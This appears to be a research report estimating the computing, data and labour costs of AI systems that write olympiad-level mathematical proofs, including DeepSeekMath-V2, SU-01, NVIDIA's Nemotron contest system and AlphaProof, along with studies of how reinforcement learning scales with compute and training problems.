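The finished model writes and checks proofs during a search. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and writes 64 critiques of each. In every later round, it takes the 64 best proofs and revises each one eight times, using a different critique each time, which makes 512 new proofs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If every revision also receives 64 critiques, one round on one problem requires 32,768 critiques.

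With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, enough to reach the gold cutoff of 35 points. It earned 73.8% of the points on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, also a gold-level score, and 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. All three contests had finished before DeepSeek-AI released the model in November 2025, and the search did not have to meet the contests' time limits.

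Shao and colleagues give no chip counts or running times for the training or the search, so the cost of DeepSeekMath-V2 is unknown. They did release the model, and both later teams built on their work.

### SU-01 and its borrowed teacher

SU-01 is much smaller, with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Li and colleagues started from P1-30B-A3B, a model already trained with RL for physics olympiads. P1-30B-A3B was good at finding answers but poor at proofs, scoring 20.0% on ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad proof problems.

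The 338,000 examples for fine-tuning came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model. They include complete solutions, critiques of solutions, and repairs. Li and colleagues dropped any example longer than 8,192 tokens and went through the rest four times, beginning each pass with the examples that the starting model predicted least well. In a trial on a different mixture of data, this order led to a score of 55.8% on a test of olympiad answers, compared with 39.5% for a random order and 24.3% for the reverse. Ordering the examples takes very little computation, but testing its effect took extra training runs.

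SU-01 then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The first 96 used 8,967 problems with checkable answers. A program compared each final answer with the key, and an open model from OpenAI judged the cases the program could not settle. The remaining 104 steps added 16,287 proof problems, and DeepSeekMath-V2 read each mathematical solution in full and marked it right or wrong.

In those later steps, about a fifth of the prompts required SU-01 to repair one of its own failed proofs. When only one of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, the training program reduced waste by keeping that proof and reusing it in later updates until SU-01 could solve the problem in half of its attempts.

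Each step of SU-01's run covered 128 problems with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 205,000 attempts. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million, but SU-01's attempts could be up to 160,000 tokens long.

### What each stage added to SU-01

Li and colleagues tested the model after every stage. In the table below, the answer column uses the same kind of test as the ordering trial. The other columns show the model's scores on the two halves of ProofBench, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded.

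| Stage | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| RL on final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| RL on whole proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| Search added after training | not given | 91.0% | 49.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at writing proofs but worse at finding answers. RL on final answers then raised the basic proof score by 19 points, although that stage didn't reward good proofs. Training with the expensive proof judge barely changed the basic score but added 13 points on the advanced problems. A team that only needs routine proofs might therefore manage without such a judge, at least if its model has already been trained on good proofs. The stages ran in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how well RL on proofs would work without the earlier ones.

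On the IMO 2025 problems, SU-01 scored 21 points when it answered directly. It solved Problem 2, came within a point of full marks on Problems 4 and 5, and earned almost no points on the other three. With search, it solved every problem except the sixth and scored 35. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, search raised its score from 15 to 35, matching the best score among the 340 human competitors.

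The direct scores came from an automatic grader with reference solutions. Three olympiad gold medalists graded the proofs from the search, and the lowest of their scores counted. The gains of 14 and 20 points therefore reflect both the search and the change of grader.

SU-01 searches for proofs using a loop published by Huang and Yang. It drafts a proof, then revises and checks it, accepting it after five successful checks in a row. Each problem gets up to ten runs, each with up to 30 cycles of revision and checking. On the 2026 problems, a typical first draft took 106,000 tokens, a revision 83,000 and a check about 29,000. At those lengths, a run that succeeds immediately would use about 330,000 tokens, and ten full-length runs about 35 million.

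### What SU-01's bill leaves out

Li and colleagues used 8 GPUs for fine-tuning and 64 for RL, plus 32 to run DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. They do not name the chip or give the running times. Each day of the stage with the proof judge would have used 2,304 GPU-hours, or about $5,700 if the chips were H100s at $2.49 an hour.

SU-01's training cost covers very little of the proof expertise in the system. DeepSeekMath-V2 provided the judgments, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which wrote the examples, had itself been trained with the same kind of proof rewards. DeepSeek-AI had already paid the mathematicians who scored proofs and critiques. Without search, SU-01 roughly matched Speciale, its larger teacher, on ProofBench, scoring 57.6% to Speciale's 56.0%. With search, SU-01 scored much higher than Speciale, but Speciale was tested without the same search loop.

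Li and colleagues compare their 338,000 examples with about 26.6 million for an NVIDIA model of the same size. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, that model also reached gold level on the IMO 2025 problems, as graded by a co-author with an IMO gold medal. The comparison shows that a much smaller set is enough for olympiad proofs if the starting model is already capable. It is weaker evidence of which team spent its money more efficiently, because NVIDIA's examples also covered programming, conversation, science and tool use.

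Two general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, already scored higher on ProofBench without the search loop (72.6% and 80.7%) than SU-01 did with it (70.2%). SU-01's advantage is that it is small enough for a modest research group to run and train.

### How NVIDIA trained its specialists

NVIDIA's system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general model as released, a copy fine-tuned further on proofs, and a copy trained on proofs with RL. Moshkov and colleagues trained each copy directly from the general model, so the RL copy was not trained on the new fine-tuning examples.

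The general model had already been trained on proofs. Its fine-tuning data, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, included 3.7 million mathematical solutions, as well as examples of writing, checking and correcting proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale generated the proof examples from problems in the same AoPS collection that later supplied problems for both specialists. Any comparison between the general model and the specialists therefore measures the effect of additional proof training. The gap would probably be larger if the general model had had no proof training.

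For the fine-tuned copy, Moshkov and colleagues selected 15,879 hard problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt them. Problems without a full solution went through up to three rounds of criticism and revision. After filtering, 414,890 examples remained, on 15,818 problems:

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 |
| Revising a proof | 67,971 |
| Judging a proof | 236,360 |
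| Judging a critique | 52,016 |

More than two-thirds of the training examples teach some kind of judgment. The team trained the model on 512 NVIDIA GB200 chips. One pass through the data took about 1,600 steps, and the team kept the version from step 1,300 because it did best on 133 test problems.

Each update to the RL copy used 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, so one pass through its 9,597 problems would take 75 updates and about 154,000 attempts. According to *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, NVIDIA's public description of the model, the prompts asked for a self-assessment as well as a proof. The reward largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's, but Moshkov and colleagues put all the weight on the proof rather than the self-assessment.

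### What the training may have cost

NVIDIA has not published how many hours either run took, so only daily figures can be calculated. The fine-tuning run used 512 chips, or 12,288 GPU-hours a day. The RL run used 272 machines with four chips each, or 1,088 chips and 26,112 GPU-hours a day. Even at $2.49 an hour, the rate for the older H100, the RL run would have cost about $65,000 a day. A week would have cost about $455,000, more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek-AI reported for the added training of R1.

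It is possible to make a rough estimate for the fine-tuning, because NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math SFT* puts the training data at 39 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 55 billion × 39 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations

If each chip sustained 500 trillion useful operations a second, one pass would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, or 14 hours on 512 chips. At half that speed it would take 28 hours. The formula leaves out some of the extra work that very long texts require, so the true figure could be higher. Still, the fine-tuning itself probably took days and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

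Generating the examples may well have taken more computing than training on them. During the contest, NVIDIA's own models produced about 483,000 tokens per GPU-hour. At that rate, 39 billion tokens would take roughly 81,000 GPU-hours, about ten times the estimate for the training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a different model and may run faster or slower. The 39 billion also includes the prompts, which the model only had to read, and excludes the attempts that the filters removed. For AlphaProof, too, preparing the problems took more computing than the main RL run.

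### How the contest system searched for proofs

In the first round, each of the model's three versions wrote 128 proofs of each problem, for a total of 384 per problem. The prompts suggested eight approaches, such as proving small intermediate claims first or looking for counterexamples. The RL and fine-tuned versions then each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.

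If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best proofs so far and sent each, with up to eight critiques, to all three versions. Each version wrote four revisions of each proof, for up to 192 new proofs per round. The search could run for up to eight rounds. A final stage graded up to three candidates 48 times each on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7 and submitted the one with the highest average.

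Moshkov and colleagues also tried to reduce the judging with a variant that made three quick judgments of each first-round proof instead of up to 64, and sent only the top 32 proofs on for revision. They went back to problems that the standard search had solved after revision and traced each solution to its first draft. The quick check would have discarded that draft in 44% of cases. Experts read the 14 final proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. On hard problems, a promising first draft often looks no better than the many bad ones, so a quick filter discards many drafts that would have led to solutions.

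Sharing lessons between different proofs of the same problem didn't improve the final result either. On 51 hard problems, it led to more accepted proofs in the early rounds but ended with 42, compared with 44 for the simpler method.

### The bill for IMO 2026

For each problem, the table shows how many GPU-hours the search had used when the submitted proof appeared and when the search stopped.

| Problem | Points | Round of submitted proof | GPU-hours to that proof | GPU-hours in total |
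|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 613 | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The whole run generated 2.31 billion tokens, 707 million of them before the last submitted proof. At the H100 rate, the whole run would cost about $12,000, and the part before that proof about $3,600. GB200 chips are newer and probably rent for more, so both estimates are likely to be low.

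The four complete proofs took about 611 GPU-hours to find, or 13% of the total, and earned 28 points, one short of gold. More than half of the computing went to Problems 3 and 6, which added the two points that put the system above the gold threshold. The extra four hours on Problem 6 after the contest used another 890 GPU-hours, and the result on Problem 3 did not improve.

Each of the six submitted proofs passed the final stage within 100 minutes of the start of its session. To work this fast, the system used an average of about 530 chips at once over the nine hours of the contest. A team with 16 of these chips could do the same computing in about 12 days, so for a small group the contest's time limit may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

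### What specialist training added

Moshkov and colleagues also tested each version of the model alone, having it write, judge and revise proofs for 30 test problems worth 210 points. Each search generated 128 proofs in the first round and ran for up to eight rounds. They ran the ensemble on the same problems with the larger search it used in the contest. The first three rows count only problems with an accepted proof, while the last row also counts the best remaining proof of every other problem.

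| Point in the search | General | Fine-tuned | RL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 | 91 |
| After round 4 | 114 | 126 | 137 | 167 |
| After round 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 | 167 |
| With best remaining proofs | 162 | 165 | 180 | 188 |

The general version earned 77% of the available points with no further training. Fine-tuning more than doubled the score after one round, but by the end its advantage had shrunk to three points, less than half the value of one problem. RL added 18 points, the value of between two and three problems. For a developer willing to pay for a long search, the specialist training gave a fairly small improvement, most of it from RL.

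The team used an early run of the general version to choose the test problems, and included ten that it had failed to solve. This probably made the general version look weaker against the specialists than it would on an ordinary set. A jury of three outside models graded the proofs, and such juries can overrate proofs on hard problems.

The searches also gave each version the same number of attempts but not the same amount of computing. In the first round of the ensemble's run, 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems used about 0.3 billion tokens for the general version, 0.76 billion for the RL version and 1.6 billion for the fine-tuned one. The specialists wrote much longer answers, so part of their advantage may come from thinking for longer. The general version might have narrowed the gap with more attempts for the same money, but the experiment did not test this.

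The final scores also understate the value of the fine-tuned version, because it solves different problems from the RL version. Moshkov and colleagues started with the RL version's first-round proofs, which scored 135 points when that version picked the best proof of each problem itself. Adding another 128 attempts by the same version used about 0.8 billion tokens and raised the score to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version instead used about as many tokens and raised it to 159. Adding 128 attempts by the general version instead raised it to 140 and used less than half as many tokens.

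The ensemble scored 188 points, compared with 162 for the general version. It began with three times as many attempts per problem as any single version, so some of its lead comes from extra computing. But more attempts by one version seem to add little, which suggests that much of the lead comes from having two specialists with different training. The results do not show whether the general version alone would have reached gold at IMO 2026, where the full system passed the threshold by one point.

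### Where the judges go wrong

Moshkov and colleagues tested their judges on 300 proofs: all 25 that the ensemble had accepted on the 30 problems, and 275 that it had not accepted. They also compared other rules for accepting a proof. The rates below are useful for that comparison, but would probably differ for a sample with fewer difficult proofs.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
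|---|---|---|
| General version, 8 of 8 votes | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and fine-tuned, 16 of 16 (used at the contest) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and fine-tuned, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and fine-tuned, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The specialists are much stricter than the general version, but it is less clear that they are better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. When the contest panel needs only 12 of 16 votes, its error rates come close to those of the general version. All of these figures are highly uncertain, and the 1.1% rate is based on just two proofs. The specialists' strictness was still useful in the contest, where accepting an incorrect proof is worse than rejecting a correct one.

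One of those two proofs had a minor gap and got 6 points from the jury. The other was worthless because it assumed that rearranging the columns of a grid would make no difference, and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three versions gave this proof full marks in all eight of their judgments, so more votes from the same models would not have caught the mistake. SU-01 made the same kind of error on Problem 6 of IMO 2025. Both systems learned from proofs by DeepSeek models, which might explain a shared weakness, though two cases are too few to establish that.

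In the contest, the panel and the outside jury made another shared error by giving too much credit on Problems 3 and 6. The search on these two problems ran until time was up, so the panel evidently never unanimously accepted a proof of either one, but its average scores were still too high. Judges from different companies can therefore make the same mistake.

### The three systems by cost layer

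SU-01 and the Nemotron system both took proofs or judgments from DeepSeek's models, and neither team's chip count includes the chips used to train those models. The daily rates and SU-01's token range in the table are calculated from the published settings.

| Cost layer | DeepSeekMath-V2 | SU-01 | Nemotron system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base | P1-30B-A3B, already trained for physics olympiads | Nemotron 3 Ultra, already trained on proofs |
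| Help from other models | First proofs from an earlier DeepSeek model | 338,000 examples from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale; DeepSeekMath-V2 as proof judge | 414,890 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro; DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to select RL problems |
| Fine-tuning | Cost not published | 8 chips, or 192 GPU-hours a day | 512 GB200 chips, or 12,288 GPU-hours a day |
| RL | 17,503 problems; cost not published | 64 chips plus 32 for the judge, or 2,304 GPU-hours a day | 1,088 GB200 chips, or 26,112 GPU-hours a day |
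| Length of training | Not published | 200 RL steps; hours not published | Hours not published |
| Search | Up to 16 rounds per problem; cost not published | About 0.3 to 35 million tokens per problem | 4,785 GPU-hours for six problems |
| IMO result | 35 points on the 2025 problems, after the contest | 35 points on the 2025 problems, after the contest | 30 points in 2026, official |

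## Team size, calendar time and expert labour

These chip costs don't include the cost of the people who built the systems. There is also less evidence about labour than about chips, because developers publish author lists, acknowledgements and a few interviews, but not hours worked.

### AlphaProof

The AlphaProof paper has 39 authors. One of them, Julian Schrittwieser, says the project ran from early 2022 to the olympiad in July 2024, about two and a half years. Hubert and colleagues estimate in the paper that translating problems into Lean took as much computing as ten five-day runs on 2,000 chips, and that the main reinforcement learning took the equivalent of 20 days on 4,000 chips. Run one after another, these main training stages would take 70 days. Most of the remaining time presumably went into research, such as building the Lean environment and testing methods.

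When Google DeepMind announced the result in 2024, it credited AlphaProof's developers by role:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Leads | 3 |
| Key contributors | 16 |
| Informal systems, such as guessing answers | 8 |
| Lean experts | 9 |
| Past contributors | 10 |
| Advisers | 2 |

Of these 48 people, 14 are not on the paper's author list, including four of the nine Lean experts and nine of the ten past contributors. Five of the paper's authors are not in the table, including Demis Hassabis, the head of the company. AlphaGeometry 2 had another eight named developers, who appear in neither count.

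### The two gold medals of 2025

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei said the core team was three people, himself, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. The final push for the contest lasted a couple of months, and the ideas had started to come together perhaps six months before the interview. Brown said that Wei had done most of the work. If Wei spent six months on it and the other two spent two months each, the total is ten person-months. This total excludes OpenAI's staff for pretraining, RL and running the models, though Wei said the result depended on them too.

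Google's team looks much larger. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, name about 100 people: 37 leads and key contributors, 16 people from the underlying Deep Think and post-training work, and 50 experts who provided data and evaluations.

Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*, an interview with Yi Tay, who helped lead the training, describes a much smaller effort, in which four co-captains trained the contest version of the model in about a week. That week covers only the last step. Google had already tried an earlier natural-language system, with three leaders and 13 key contributors, on the 2024 problems. Tay's wider team grew from about a dozen researchers to more than 300 over 18 months.

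OpenAI and Google each solved five problems at the same IMO, so the gap between three people and 100 probably reflects whom each company counted more than how much work the result took. Google's own count changed between versions of its announcement. An earlier version, reposted as AI Singapore's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), thanks 40 experts for data and evaluations, while the later version thanks 50. The earlier version also lists several people under "related teams" whom the later one includes among the leads and key contributors.

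### Author lists for other systems

For most other systems, the author list is the only available measure of team size. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes Harmonic's Lean prover, has 23 authors, according to the reference list in *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026). No comparable figure is available for Axiom Math.

| System | Authors | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
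| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 9 | References in Moshkov and colleagues |
| Seed-Prover | 36 | References in Moshkov and colleagues |
| Aristotle | 23 | References in *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* |
| SU-01 | 28, of whom 5 are marked as core contributors | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron contest system | 6 | Moshkov and colleagues |

The SU-01 and Nemotron papers give no durations for the work, and release dates set only loose limits. DeepSeek-AI described the model that generated SU-01's training examples in December 2025, so producing the final version of that data and training on it took less than a year. NVIDIA published its report on Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, a month before the IMO, but the contest paper's six authors all worked on that base model too and could have started before its release.

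An author list doesn't distinguish someone who worked full-time for two years from someone who advised for a few weeks, and it leaves out nearly everyone whose earlier work the team used. The paper on P1-30B-A3B, SU-01's starting model, has 28 authors, 12 of whom also appear on the SU-01 paper. Together, the two papers have 44 different authors. Li and colleagues trained SU-01 with the open-source program slime and ran it with another, SGLang, and they thank both projects in the acknowledgements.

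The difference in author count is greatest for NVIDIA. Its contest paper has six authors, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has about 570. Even the longer list may leave out people who built or ran the data centres.

### Expert work that remained

AlphaProof's experts put about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand to train the translator. Hubert and colleagues don't say how long this took. If each problem took one to four hours and a working year has 1,800 hours, the work would have taken 1.4 to 5.6 person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, it would have cost $0.4 million to $1.7 million.

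The translator then worked through about a million problems. Doing this by hand, at an hour per problem, would have taken about 560 person-years and cost $167 million, while the computing cost about $6.5 million at list price. Even allowing for the translator's errors, this saved much labour.

A panel of about three Lean experts also checked the translator by comparing successive versions of it. Each comparison required them to judge 200 translations, two for each of 100 problems. The AlphaProof team also corrected faulty statements in two public test sets and wrote about 100 elementary theorems that Lean's library lacked.

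Provers can now do some of this checking. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean textbook on analysis, the prover found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples.

Systems that write proofs in ordinary language need people who can grade olympiad proofs, but not Lean experts. Brown and Hsu both said they could not grade their own model's proofs. OpenAI hired former IMO medallists, and three of them had to agree on each proof. SU-01's developers also used three medallists. DeepSeek-AI automated grading late in training but still had mathematicians grade its contest results.

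Developers also need new problems for their tests. NVIDIA worked with Titu Andreescu, a mathematics educator who writes olympiad problems, to produce 200 previously unpublished ones. Andreescu and four others also helped grade proofs.

Some expert work never appears in a developer's costs. Official IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs in 2025 and NVIDIA's in 2026. Some of SU-01's training problems came from online forums, teaching materials by the olympiad coach Evan Chen, and a public collection of human-graded proofs. Google DeepMind said AlphaProof would not have been possible without the many contributors to Lean and its library.

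### A rough estimate of person-years

AlphaProof and the Nemotron contest system are useful to compare because the computing costs of both are at least partly known. The estimate below assumes that AlphaProof's 39 authors spent half their working time on the project for two and a half years, and that Nemotron's six NVIDIA authors worked full-time for six months. It uses a cost of $300,000 per person-year for both.

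| | AlphaProof | Nemotron contest system |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 6 |
| Calendar time | 2.5 years | 6 months (assumed) |
| Share of working time (assumed) | 50% | 100% |
| Person-years | 49 | 3 |
| Salary bill | $14.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Computing bill | $11.7 million | about $0.7 million |

AlphaProof's computing bill is the list-price rental for its specialist training. The Nemotron figure uses a rate of $2.49 per GPU-hour and consists of:

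- about $200,000 to generate the fine-tuning examples
- up to $36,000 for the fine-tuning itself
- $455,000 for an assumed week of RL
- $12,000 for the contest run

These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. AlphaProof's salary bill falls to $7.3 million if its team spent a quarter of their time on the project, and rises to $29 million if they all worked full-time. For NVIDIA's team, three months of salaries would cost $450,000 and a year would cost $1.8 million. Two more weeks of RL would add about $0.9 million to the computing bill. Researchers at leading AI companies may also cost well over $300,000 a year, which would raise both salary bills.

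AlphaProof's salary and computing figures also differ slightly in scope. The salary estimate stops in July 2024, while the computing figure is for the version in the later paper. Neither covers the tests on past IMO problems, which would add up to $8.4 million at list price.

The estimate suggests that people and chips cost about the same in each project, though it can't show which cost more. It also suggests that a budget based only on chip-hours could leave out half the cost or more.

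### When a small team is enough

On these assumptions, the later system took about one-sixteenth as much labour as the earlier one. A team of six with a budget of $1 million to $2 million could plausibly train an existing strong model to write gold-level proofs. OpenAI's core team of three and SU-01's five core contributors support this estimate. SU-01 is the best evidence of what outsiders could do, because its developers relied on models and software that anyone can download, whereas OpenAI's team had access to a private model and the company's own training systems.

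But these projects all succeeded, and small teams that fail are less likely to publish. About two months before the 2025 contest, one of Brown's colleagues put OpenAI's chance of gold at less than one in three. If a third of such attempts succeed, each success takes three attempts on average. At ten person-months per attempt, that is 30 person-months, or two and a half person-years.

A small team's work may also have more lasting value if its methods are general. Brown and Wei had both worked on AI for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown had also worked on poker. Brown said those projects took years and that, with AI improving so quickly, another single-task system did not seem the best use of their time. The team therefore chose methods that OpenAI could use in other products, so only part of its salaries should count as a cost of olympiad mathematics.

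The base model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, also serves many purposes, so only part of its development should count toward the cost of one contest. However, a developer without such a model would have to build or obtain one. If each of its roughly 570 authors spent a tenth of a year on it, the total would be 57 person-years, more than the estimate for AlphaProof. If they averaged half a year, it would be 285 person-years, or about $86 million in salaries.

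AlphaProof's developers pretrained their own prover, but it was small and they still relied on Gemini. The small groups at OpenAI and NVIDIA and the SU-01 team all built on existing models. Their results are good evidence that a few people can do the last stage, but they don't show that a few people could build the underlying model.

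## Experiments on how much compute and data reinforcement training needs

The developers of AlphaProof, SU-01 and the Nemotron system each describe a successful training run, but not whether half the compute or a tenth of the problems would have worked nearly as well. Other researchers have tested this by training the same model many times and changing one thing at a time. Their models are mostly small, and nearly all their tests require a short answer that a program can check.

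### Accuracy against compute

The largest of these studies, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or about $1 million at the H100 rate of $2.49 an hour. The researchers mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and keeping 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the pass rate is the share of correct attempts.

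Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

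For the longest run, the fitted ceiling was 64.5%, the midpoint 10,909 GPU-hours and the steepness 1.70. After 50,000 hours, M ÷ C is 0.218, and raising that to the power 1.70 gives 0.075. The model has then made 1 ÷ 1.075, or 93%, of its possible gain. The same calculation at other points gives:

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
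| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

At $2.49 an hour, the second 50,000 hours would cost about $125,000 and produce less than 5% of the total gain. If the model had started with a pass rate of 30%, those hours would raise the rate from 62.1% to 63.7%.

The ceiling depends on the model, the problems and the training method. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a fitted ceiling of 71% and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the smaller model write longer answers raised its ceiling from 61% to 64.5% but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 hours to 11,300. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular refinements mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

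### How well short runs predict long ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and the results from there to 100,000 hours closely followed the prediction. They had similar success predicting 16,000-hour runs from the first 8,000 hours, and a 45,000-hour run of Scout from the first 16,000.

These predictions were easier than they might seem from the number of hours, because each run had already made about 90% of its possible gain when the prediction began, according to the fitted curves. Only the nearly flat end remained to be predicted. The choice of curve still mattered, since a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same 50,000 hours.

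Short runs can also favour the wrong method. After 5,000 hours, a small-batch run had made 79% of its gain and a large-batch run had made 21%. But the small-batch run was heading for a lower ceiling, 61% compared with 64.5%. The margin of error, estimated from three repeats of the same run, was about 2 points, so the difference is probably real.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After 200 training steps, an S-curve and a straight line, both fitted against the logarithm of compute, were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that also included programming problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A team that has seen only the rising part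 of the curve therefore can't tell where performance will level off.

### The starting model and the number of attempts

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of test problems each model got wrong and found

log(error) = −k × log(compute) + E

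where k measures how efficiently the model learns and E is a constant. If k were 0.1, doubling the compute would multiply the error by 0.93 and reduce an error of 50% to about 47%. Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. On a small budget, the 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion one, because each step cost less and it could take more of them. Taken literally, the formula would eventually bring the error to zero, so it is probably reliable only near the range that Tan and colleagues tested.

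Pretraining also affects what RL can achieve. Testing this on large language models would be very expensive, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess. The researchers pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied RL to chess puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better before RL generally scored higher on the puzzles afterwards. When total compute was small, it was best to use almost all of it for pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

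Shen and colleagues then pretrained versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The versions with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after the same amount of it. If this also holds for much larger models, how much RL a specialist model needs depends partly on how weak its starting model was, and a later team with a better base model could reach the same level with less RL.

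A developer must also decide how to divide the RL budget. In *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), Cheng, Xie and colleagues write the number of attempts as

attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

A training run with 32 problems per step, 16 attempts at each problem and 1,000 steps makes 512,000 attempts in total. The experiments used about 120,000 hours on NVIDIA H200 chips to test different ways of dividing the total among problems, attempts and steps, with three models of 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. As the total grew, making more attempts at each problem gave better results, up to a limit. The limit was 512 attempts on problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and lower on problems that it solved at most one time in 16.

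The extra attempts made the model more reliable on easier problems and uncovered rare successes on hard ones. For a problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts, going from 16 attempts to 128 cuts the chance that they all fail from 85% to 28%. The larger group takes eight times as much compute, which is one reason hard olympiad problems are expensive to train on.

### Training on a single problem

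Reinforcement training can need surprisingly few problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 school contest problems, and on five other sets, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

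| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key says 12.8. The untrained model could already do the earlier steps with high probability, so the problem can't have taught it much mathematics. Many other problems worked nearly as well, but not those the model almost never solved, because they produced almost no reward.

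Training on one problem saves data but not computation. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in every step, or more than a million in 1,000 steps. By step 100 it was solving the problem nearly every time, but its test scores kept improving for well over 1,000 steps. Eventually its written reasoning on the training problem became a mixture of correct steps and multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

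Training on one mathematics problem also raised the same model's score on ARC-Easy, a test of non-mathematical reasoning, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a similar approach that uses a single carefully chosen problem to improve reasoning in several subjects. A single problem can't contain the knowledge these tests require, so the training probably changes how the model uses what it already knows.

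### How many problems, and how hard

Tan and colleagues tested repetition with a larger set of problems, keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying how many different problems it contained. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting, in which a model does well on its training problems but becomes worse at new ones. This suggests that 2,000 problems used 25 times each could train a model about as well as 50,000 problems used once.

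The difficulty of training problems may matter more than their number. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that, on computer-generated puzzles about counting, graphs and spatial reasoning, mixing easy and hard puzzles made training up to five times as efficient for the same number of examples. Models trained on small sets of easy puzzles also improved on harder ones. These results may not hold for olympiad problems, which are much less uniform than puzzles that a program can generate at any level of difficulty.

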